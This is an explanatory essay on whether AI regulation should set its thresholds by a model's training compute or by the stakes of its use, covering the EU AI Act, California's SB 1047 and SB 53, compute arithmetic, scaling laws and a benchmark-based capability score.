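# Regulating AI by the capability of the model or by the stakes of the decision

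## What a regulatory threshold does and where it can be placed

In AI regulation, a threshold separates the cases a rule covers from those it does not. Legislators have set thresholds at two levels, the model and the decision. A model-level threshold is based on a property of the AI model itself, most often the amount of computation used to train it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has extra duties, however people later use the model. A decision-level threshold is based on the stakes of a use. A company that sells or runs software for deciding who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment has duties under it, regardless of the size of the model.

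The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has thresholds based on both the capability of the model and the stakes of the decision. California's legislature passed a bill that year with only a model-level threshold, and the governor vetoed it, partly because it did not account for how people would use the models.

### Sorting cases cheaply

The duties in AI laws take money and specialists' time, so no regulator could impose them on every piece of software that contains a model. Nor could a regulator afford to examine all that software to decide which pieces should be covered. A threshold avoids that examination by sorting on something people can check quickly. Banks in the United States, for instance, must report cash transactions above $10,000, so nobody has to decide first whether a particular deposit looks like money laundering.

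Toner and Fist, who drew lessons from a series of workshops on regulating the most advanced models, point out that people evade the bank rule by splitting a large transaction into several small ones. But they also see the appeal of a sorting rule that is easy to apply. When they wrote, the models that needed the most computation cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a threshold set high enough exempts small developers automatically.

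Every rule of this sort has a trigger, which is the fact that brings a case under the rule, and a duty, which is what somebody must then do. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, the trigger was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The duty was mostly to tell the government that the run was happening, how the company protected the finished model from theft, and what its testers found when they tried to make the model misbehave. The AI Act's strictest model rules have a lower trigger, 10^25 operations, and their duties go further, since the developer must also assess and reduce the risks it finds.

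Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, base much of their defence of compute thresholds on this separation. They argue that training compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models for closer review, and that the review should determine which safeguards a model needs. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, takes the same position and adds that regulators need a way to update the threshold.

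An objection to a trigger is sometimes an objection to the duty it imposes. A crude trigger does little damage if developers only have to fill in a form. If the duty is expensive, they have a strong reason to stay below the threshold, which is why Toner and Fist expected them to find creative ways of counting their computation.

### One product, from training to a decision about a person

A tool that sorts job applications begins with a developer who designs a model and trains it on an enormous amount of data using many chips. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model its general abilities and accounts for most of the training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in the training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

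The developer then improves the model by fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that the highest figure they knew of for a general model was about 14%. But they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

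Next the developer releases the model, and a software firm pays for access to it. The firm adds an interface, a connection to employers' records and instructions describing a good candidate. Under the AI Act, the firm is now the provider of an AI system, and the model is one component of that system. If the firm finds the large model too expensive to run, it might instead use distillation, which means training a small model on the large one's answers until the small one sorts CVs about as well.

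An employer that buys the tool becomes what the Act calls its deployer. Each time the model scores a CV, it performs inference, meaning that it runs on new input. One inference takes very little computation compared with a training run. But a popular model answers so many requests that the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A recruiter then sees the applicants ranked by score, and the one in 214th place does not get an interview.

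The model-level line falls near the start of that history. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, so it knows whether the model will be above the line long before anyone considers using it for recruitment. The decision-level line falls where the software firm offers its tool for sorting applicants. When the Commission presented its plans for the Act, Euronews (2021) listed CV-sorting applications among the examples of high-risk AI. If the firm replaces the large model with a small distilled one, the tool may no longer contain any model above the model-level line, but its status under the decision-level line stays the same. If someone puts the large model into a recipe app, the developer still has its duties, and the app's maker probably has very few.

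Real cases can be less orderly, as in an example from Boine and Rolnick that Lenhart, Adams and colleagues repeat in a guide to how laws define AI. A schoolteacher decides to evaluate students with a general language model. No firm offered the model for grading, so a decision-level threshold could not have applied at the point of sale. Under the Act, a person who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and must do a provider's paperwork. It is unclear whether this rule would make either the teacher or the school a provider.

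### What the line is trying to track

Both kinds of threshold are meant to capture the scale of consequence, meaning how much is at stake. This depends on how many people the system affects, how severe the harm to them could be, how probable it is, and whether anyone could reverse it. The AI Act's own definition of risk, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, combines only the probability and severity of harm. The number of people affected does matter elsewhere. For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, by their faces for example), the original proposal considered the scale of the consequences alongside their seriousness and probability, according to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions (2021). Reversibility could be counted as part of severity, but it is worth assessing separately because an official may be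 able to restore a wrongly refused benefit within a week, yet restoring it may not repair the harm if the family has already lost its home.

An invented example shows why the components are hard to combine. Suppose the hiring tool scores 200,000 applicants a year and wrongly screens out 2% of them. Each year, 4,000 people lose a chance at one job, though they can usually apply for another. Now suppose a very capable model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of giving somebody decisive help with an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, though in almost every year the toll would be zero. Multiplying probability by harm does not settle which system has the greater scale of consequence, because somebody still has to decide how many lost chances at a job weigh as much as a death. The comparison also depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which nobody has a reliable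 way to measure.

Developers need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them, but at that point the number of people affected is unknown, the severity of the harm depends on uses that nobody has thought of yet, and its probability is a guess. The law therefore has to use a proxy, a property that people can measure in time and that tends to correlate with the risk.

Training compute is one such proxy. More compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly smoothly, and lower error tends to bring more abilities, though less predictably. A model with more abilities can be misused in more ways, and people also use it more widely and rely on it more. The connection between compute and harm is therefore loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They concede that capability tests track risk better,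 but they prefer compute for the first filter because developers can calculate it easily and early, and because outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check it.

A decision-level threshold doesn't measure consequences directly either. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that the Act's high-risk category also relies on a proxy, the use for which the provider intends the system. Intended use is a decent guide to how badly a mistake could hurt one person, but a poor guide to how many people are exposed. A CV sorter, for example, has the same intended use at a bakery with six applicants as at a multinational with half a million.

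A threshold based on a proxy can miss high-consequence systems or raise false alarms by catching low-consequence ones. Heim and Koessler describe this trade-off for compute thresholds, which may include many harmless models if set low and leave out dangerous ones if set high. Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other, so to reduce both, legislators need a better proxy or a combination of proxies that is more informative than any one of them alone. The right threshold also depends on how much harm each error does. The harm from a false alarm is roughly the burden of complying with the duty, so a light reporting duty can justify a much lower threshold than a heavy programme of audits.

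### How the AI Act came to have two regimes

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) had only one regime, which sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Whether a system counted as high-risk depended on its intended purpose, on the assumption that every system has one.

The difficulty appeared in the negotiating papers seven months later. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text drafted by the Slovenian presidency, contained a new article on general-purpose AI systems. Under that article, such systems would have had no intended purpose in the Act's sense, and selling or using one would have triggered none of the requirements. This was consistent with the original design, but it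 would have left the makers of the most versatile systems with no duties under the Act for putting them on the market.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Council approved its negotiating position in December 2022 and Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), and general-purpose models remained in dispute until the end of the negotiations. Lenhart and colleagues describe three positions. Parliament wanted public disclosures about all foundation models (its term for roughly the same thing as general-purpose models), whatever their level of risk. The Council, worried about young European firms, preferred a code of conduct and self-regulation. The Commission proposed tiers, with heavier burdens on the most capable models, and the final text has tiers.

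Lawmakers could have kept the single regime. Meyers and colleagues observe that a model does nothing useful until somebody builds it into a system, so the system's provider could have been held responsible, with the level of risk determined by each use. They give several reasons why this did not happen. Firms that built systems protested that they could not answer for faults in someone else's model, and model developers replied that they could not answer for uses they had no part in. Lawmakers did not want the two sides blaming each other. They also sensed that some risks came from the models themselves, whatever their purpose, and feared that one model would face conflicting rules.

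Meyers and colleagues have reservations about the result. They think distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models may soon make compute a poor guide to risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of the project behind the paper, although Meyers and colleagues state that the views are theirs alone. Their account of why the Act has two regimes does not depend on these reservations.

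### The veto of SB 1047

In California, Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, instead set its threshold by model. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the accompanying compute threshold as 10^26 FLOP. Developers of these models would have had to run safety tests and adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

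In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the debate as being about whether the threshold should depend on "the cost and number of computations needed" to develop a model, or whether the state should evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He criticised the bill for both misses and false alarms. It would leave out smaller, specialised models that might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so, and give the public a false sense of security. It would also apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. But he agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

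Newsom's message is weaker on the alternative. Every threshold is meant to track actual risk, which no developer can look up. His specific criticism is that the bill ignores whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, takes part in critical decisions or handles sensitive data. These are also proxies for risk, at the level of the decision. They fit a hiring tool well, but fit catastrophic harm, the bill's target, much less well. A person who wants a model's help with a chemical weapon is not deploying it in a hospital or a bank, and no provider will list that use as the intended purpose.

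## Thresholds set by training compute

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's second attempt to regulate the most capable models, exactly a year after he vetoed the first, SB 1047. Both bills set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same threshold, and the EU began enforcing a lower one in August 2026. Under all these laws, developers have to calculate their training compute themselves, and there are two ways to do so.

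### Counting the operations

One way for a developer to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, the maximum number of operations each chip can perform per second, and the utilisation, which is the share of that maximum the chips reached.

Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Chips run slower than this in real training because they wait for data from memory and from each other. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 A100s need about 13 weeks to reach 10^25 operations and two and a half years to reach 10^26.

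The other method needs no information about the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

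Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The model's training compute is almost four times the EU's threshold but less than 40% of the threshold in the American laws.

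The formula assumes that every parameter helps process every token. If a model sends each token through only part of the network, the developer should count only the parameters each token uses. The problem with the hardware method is that the chips' records also include crashed runs and experiments. A study for the European Commission's research centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), suggests comparing the two results to check what developers declare.

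People disagree more about which operations belong in the total. Recital 111, in the AI Act's preamble, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by a model). Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would require continued measurement. But Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study with Erben and colleagues, which recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, apart from specific exclusions. They acknowledge in a footnote that a year earlier "our recommendations would likely have been different".

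New training methods explain much of the change. Suppose a model learns mathematics by attempting problems and then training on its successful attempts. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If only one attempt in ten is good enough to keep, the model uses 20 operations per parameter on writing for every six on training. The total is either 26 or 6, depending on whether the definition of training compute includes the writing. Outsiders can seldom tell how large this effect is. When Erben and colleagues wrote, only DeepSeek had shared details of how it trained such reasoning models.

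### Why compute predicts capability

The case for counting operations at all rests on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. The quantity they measured was loss, the size of a model's errors when it predicts text. In a simple form, the law is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and researchers fit the constants a and b to the results of their training runs. If b is 0.05 (a value chosen for illustration), ten times as much compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by about 0.89. That is a fall of 11%, and the next fall of 11% takes another tenfold increase. This makes powers of ten a natural unit for thresholds. It also means that a model just above 10^25 is hardly different from one just below.

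A scaling law predicts loss, which is only the first link in the loose chain from compute to harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions that nest one proxy inside another in this way easily become disconnected from their original purpose. It also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

The constants are also specific to a particular architecture and training method. A better method produces a new curve, with lower loss for the same compute, but a legal threshold of 10^25 stays the same.

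### The lines in current law

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado writes that the EU and three American states have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models. A bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would add a federal definition that matches California's. The threshold of 10^26 training operations first appeared in President Biden's executive order, when no model on the market had reached it.

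| Law | Compute line | Revenue condition | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Applies since August 2025; enforcement began in August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report training plans, security measures and the results of adversarial tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
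| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million or more for the strictest duties | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a risk framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Publish safety protocols and report safety incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Risk frameworks, audits and reporting, in Maldonado's summary of such laws | Enacted |

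EU law presumes that a model above the compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that providers should notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they meet it. They can also argue that their model is an exception. Unless they succeed, they must address risks such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. The European Commission says that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released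 in July 2024, is one of them.

The EU has a second, lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The heavier duties in the table apply in addition to these.

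Executive Order 14110 set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Developers had to report these models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. Presumably the drafters thought that a narrow model could become dangerous in its own field with far less computation. No law in the table that is still in force has an equivalent. Both figures were supposed to apply only until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, which it would then keep up to date. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). That is the combined maximum speed of about 320,000 A100s.

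In California, a developer's revenue affects its duties but not whether the law covers it. A start-up that trained a model above 10^26 operations would still have to report on it, but only a developer with $500 million or more in revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's second condition was originally a minimum of $100 million in compute costs, and its law also covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language.

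### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that governments should not rely on compute thresholds to contain risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. In reply, Heim and Koessler accept that she points to relevant challenges, but say her paper "lacks nuance" about what a threshold can and should do and describes the existing rules inaccurately.

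Hooker and Heim and Koessler are partly arguing about different things, since Heim and Koessler want compute only as a first filter. The more serious error for such a filter is to miss a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody then has to test it. Later tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, at some expense. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest if dangerous models often need little compute. Heim and Koessler concede that some will, and they expect other laws to deal with part of that risk.

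Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of thresholds, contains the best argument that they will rarely miss dangerous models, at least at first. New dangerous abilities should appear first in the models with the most training compute, because the leading companies make progress by increasing compute. Regulators can test each new generation and raise the threshold if they find nothing alarming.

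Events in 2026 fit this prediction reasonably well. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that any compute filter was designed to find, for more information about safety incidents. He also describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories say the latest models have acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities. These events are evidence of where a danger first appears, but they are little help in predicting where the same danger will be three years later.

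Erben and colleagues give Hooker more support than one might expect from a study Heim co-wrote. They report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. OpenAI's o1, for example, gets some of its ability from extra computation while answering. Developers also train on data from other models and update their products so often that it is hard to say when a new model begins. They still think compute is the best proxy available before deployment, but they no longer want it to track a particular level of capability. Instead, Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

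Heim and Koessler's other premises hold up unevenly.

They say training compute is easy to measure, though they acknowledge that no standard method exists. They consider this a minor problem because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so small differences in method soon stop mattering. This holds for Llama 3.1 405B, which no plausible change of method would bring under 10^25. But the method does matter for models near the threshold and for models whose developers generate huge amounts of training data. In the mathematics example above, the choice of definition changed the measured compute by more than a year of growth would.

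Developers usually know in advance how much compute a training run will use, because a large run takes months to plan and they have to reserve the chips before it starts. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit those resources. No test of a model's abilities could give such early warning, because the model doesn't exist yet. The only complication is that a developer who updates a model frequently may cross the threshold through a series of additions without ever planning one large run.

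The gap between theory and practice is widest in outside verification. In April 2026, Ansari surveyed the rules and found that the EU and the United States had relied on developers' self-reported figures. No jurisdiction he examined had an independent technical way to check those figures or to find undeclared training runs.

Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of what an inspector would want, Ansari writes, but they leave out developers that train on their own premises, and no one combines the records of different providers. Software can recognise AI training from its use of power and network connections, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers trying to disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common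 enough. The open letter that Uuk describes includes a request that the EU build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their compute.

Transformer argues that a company is very unlikely to hide a frontier training run, because it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie brazenly to the government. This seems right for outright lies, but the argument doesn't cover a developer that uses 1.1 × 10^25 operations, leaves out those that generated synthetic data, reports 0.9 × 10^25 and can defend its reading of the rules.

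Compute thresholds now exempt small firms automatically, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this exemption weakens as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. SB 1047's $100 million cost condition was a safeguard against this. The state laws now use revenue to exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties. The EU's threshold has no cost or revenue condition, which helps explain why some European governments want to raise it.

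### How a fixed line drifts

If training methods become g times more efficient each year, a capability that once required C operations requires C / g^t after t years. Suppose a capability requires 10^25 FLOP today, exactly the EU's threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same capability requires 10^25 / 27 FLOP three years later, or about 3.7 × 10^23. If it improves sixfold a year, the capability requires 10^25 / 216 FLOP, or about 4.6 × 10^22.

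The second result is also below the EU's lower threshold, the indicative figure for counting a model as general-purpose. A developer could then reproduce a model that was once subject to the Act's heaviest duties without reaching even that threshold. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, this would take a little over four years.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 critique from Hyperdimensional, gives a real example. About a year after the original GPT-4 came out, Cohere released an open model that outperformed it with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters. Parameters are only one of the two factors in the formula, so the saving in compute may have been smaller. Still, the example supports the article's main point that companies would cut compute even without a law, because compute is expensive. The article contrasts this with American banking law, which applies stricter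 rules to banks with more capital. Banks usually want to grow, so staying small to avoid those rules would go against their interests, whereas an AI developer that uses less compute saves money and may also escape regulation.

Heim and Koessler reply that cutting compute generally makes a model less capable and therefore less risky, so a developer gains little by avoiding the threshold this way. They specify that this holds for a given architecture and training algorithm. It is reasonable to treat both as fixed for one developer planning one training run, but not over three years.

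The number of models above any fixed threshold grows over time. A developer that trained a model with 10^25 operations and then increased its compute fourfold a year would reach 6.4 × 10^26 after three years, and other developers follow as the price of computation falls. Maldonado identifies Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. She cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By July 2025, Epoch had already identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level and another 126 that possibly reached it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

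Maldonado considers this growth a failure of the definition, since a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. She is right only if the law is supposed to pick out the most advanced models of the moment. If efficiency triples every year, a developer who uses 10^25 operations three years from now will get a model that would take 2.7 × 10^26 to train today. The extra models above the threshold will therefore be more capable than the ones the law first covered. If today's models deserve testing because they might help someone build a weapon, these later models do too.

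The EU chose the second purpose, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues follow the same idea when they recommend watching the top 10 to 20. This approach keeps the regulator's workload manageable and suits a search for dangers nobody has seen before. But a model that could help with an attack in 2026 does not become harmless in 2029 just because 20 better ones exist. It might become less dangerous if defences improve, though somebody would have to check that they had. Heim and Koessler list society's ability to cope with attacks among the reasons to move a threshold.

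Both errors therefore grow under a fixed threshold, and moving it still only reduces one by increasing the other. Hyperdimensional presents this as a dilemma for regulating by compute. A threshold that rises with the frontier will cover only the largest companies, which test their models anyway, while a fixed one will eventually cover much of the industry. The first half of that argument looks weaker after the incidents of 2026, which companies' own testing evidently did not prevent.

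*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces the version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024. That version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second test would have stayed at the same level of capability even as methods improved. Legislators later dropped it and added the $100 million cost condition, which narrowed the bill. SB 53 also lacks such a test, and Maldonado notes that it requires only an annual reassessment.

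A regulator could also count "effective compute", which multiplies the actual operations by the gain in efficiency since some base year. Heim and Koessler agree that this would track risk better. But somebody would have to measure the efficiency of each developer's methods, which companies guard closely, so the count would lose the simplicity that made compute attractive.

### Whether the EU will move its figure

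The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act empowers it to do so by a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself. Under Recital 111, the threshold should change over time to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and capability benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission has said it could also introduce other thresholds.

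Most of the pressure so far has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law. Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, according to Ansari.

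In February 2026, the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it in the following months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since then, so enforcement began with a figure that dates from 2023.

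One argument for waiting is that companies need to know which rules to prepare for, which would be harder if the threshold changed every year. Simply raising it to 10^26 also has a drawback, because Llama 3.1 405B would fall outside the presumption, along with every other model in the tenfold gap between the old threshold and the new one. The Commission could then bring back the dangerous ones only by designating them individually.

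## Thresholds set by tested capability, reach or official designation

The Commission's power to designate a single model comes from Article 51(1) of the AI Act, which does not mention compute. Under point (a), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. Under point (b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The 10^25 compute threshold appears in Article 51(2), which presumes that models above it meet point (a).

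A model with little training compute could therefore meet point (a) through its test results, and its provider would have to notify the Commission. But the Act lists no benchmarks and sets no passing score, so the provider could not tell when its model had met point (a). The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act. Until it does, designation under point (b) is the only practical way to cover a model below the compute threshold.

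### Designation and rebuttal

The Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when deciding whether to designate a model. Some describe how the developer made the model: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission may estimate from cost, time or energy. The Commission also considers what kinds of input and output the model handles, how it performs on benchmarks, how many tasks it can do without further training, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. Autonomy and tool use can be decisive, according to the Commission's Q&A on AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. The remaining criteria are the model's impact on the EU market due to its reach, and its number of registered end users.

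Only the criterion on market impact has a figure. If a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the Commission presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. This presumption does not decide the whole designation, and the Annex has no formula for weighing the criteria against each other.

The Annex mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, so the Commission could consider the danger that President Biden's order addressed with its lower threshold for biological models. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and a model that only designs proteins probably isn't one, even if its designs are dangerous.

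The Commission can begin a designation on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong has no new reason to offer and would presumably have to go to court.

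A provider that claims an exception for a model above the compute threshold must prove that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Poor results on capability tests would presumably help the provider's case, so a good test could be useful for exempting models as well as for identifying those that present systemic risks.

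Designation brings the same duties as crossing the compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* lists first the duty to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. This order is awkward for a small model, because the provider does not have to produce these results until after designation, but the Commission needs something like them to decide whether to designate the model.

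There is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model below the compute threshold. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but its page on Article 52 names none. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) doesn't mention a designation either, though this doesn't prove that there has been none. The scientific panel of 60 experts had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, so its alerts are unlikely to have played much of a role yet.

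### A capability score from benchmarks

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, released six studies by outside experts on how to apply the Act's rules for general-purpose models. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), describes a way to turn benchmark results into a single score with a cut-off, which point (a) lacks. This is the experts' proposal, not the Commission's.

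They begin by choosing benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted, test general abilities, and be cheap enough to run, with about $1,000 or three days of one expert's time as a guide. It must also leave room for improvement. They count a benchmark as saturated, and therefore useless for this purpose, once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. Their suggested set has six benchmarks:

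- MMLU-Pro, exam questions with ten possible answers each
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, in which the model works as an agent on software and machine-learning problems

The regulator then combines the results into a single score using principal components analysis. It keeps a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It subtracts the average from each column and divides by the spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results doesn't dominate. It then calculates the weights that make the combined score vary as much as possible between models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this score, the first principal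 component, as general capability.

They tried the method on 33 models and the first four benchmarks. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula was

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Finally, the regulator picks a reference model that it considers just capable enough to include and uses that model's score as the cut-off. In the trial this was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four benchmarks. The formula gives it a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. To save money, a provider would run MMLU-Pro first and could stop there if the model got less than 65%.

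In the trial, a model above the EU's compute threshold scored lower than one below it. Llama 3.1 405B, with almost four times the threshold in training compute, scored only 0.52 and would fall below the trial's cut-off. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 1.83. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens, with 37 billion parameters in use for each, so the formula from the previous section gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

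The method ranks models, but someone still has to decide where in the ranking the heavy duties begin. The number of models it catches depends mostly on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models reach the cut-off. With o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two do, and DeepSeek-V3 is not one of them.

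The ranking was fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues left out any one benchmark, the new order agreed closely with the old one (a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order). They consider this robust enough for practical purposes but call the analysis preliminary. For a legal threshold, the models near the cut-off matter more than the whole ranking. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. Four more correct answers on the 198-question GPQA-diamond benchmark would have put it above the cut-off.

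A more basic limitation is that the score measures only what the benchmarks have in common. In the trial, the first component accounted for 69% of the variation between models, and the score leaves out the rest. A model with mediocre general abilities but exceptional ability at one dangerous task would get a mediocre score, especially since none of the six benchmarks tests knowledge of weapons. Governor Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models therefore applies to this test too. Hobbhahn and colleagues claim only that their method identifies high-impact capabilities, and they leave open whether it is suitable for deciding which models present systemic risk.

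### What reach would add

A model can affect society without being especially capable. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give the example of a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation when it comes up. One such conversation hardly matters, but millions might shift public opinion. The same goes for gender stereotypes in the stories a model writes and for its mistakes about climate change. These harms are probably less severe than those people fear from the most capable models, but Röttger and colleagues think they are "almost certainly materialising right now".

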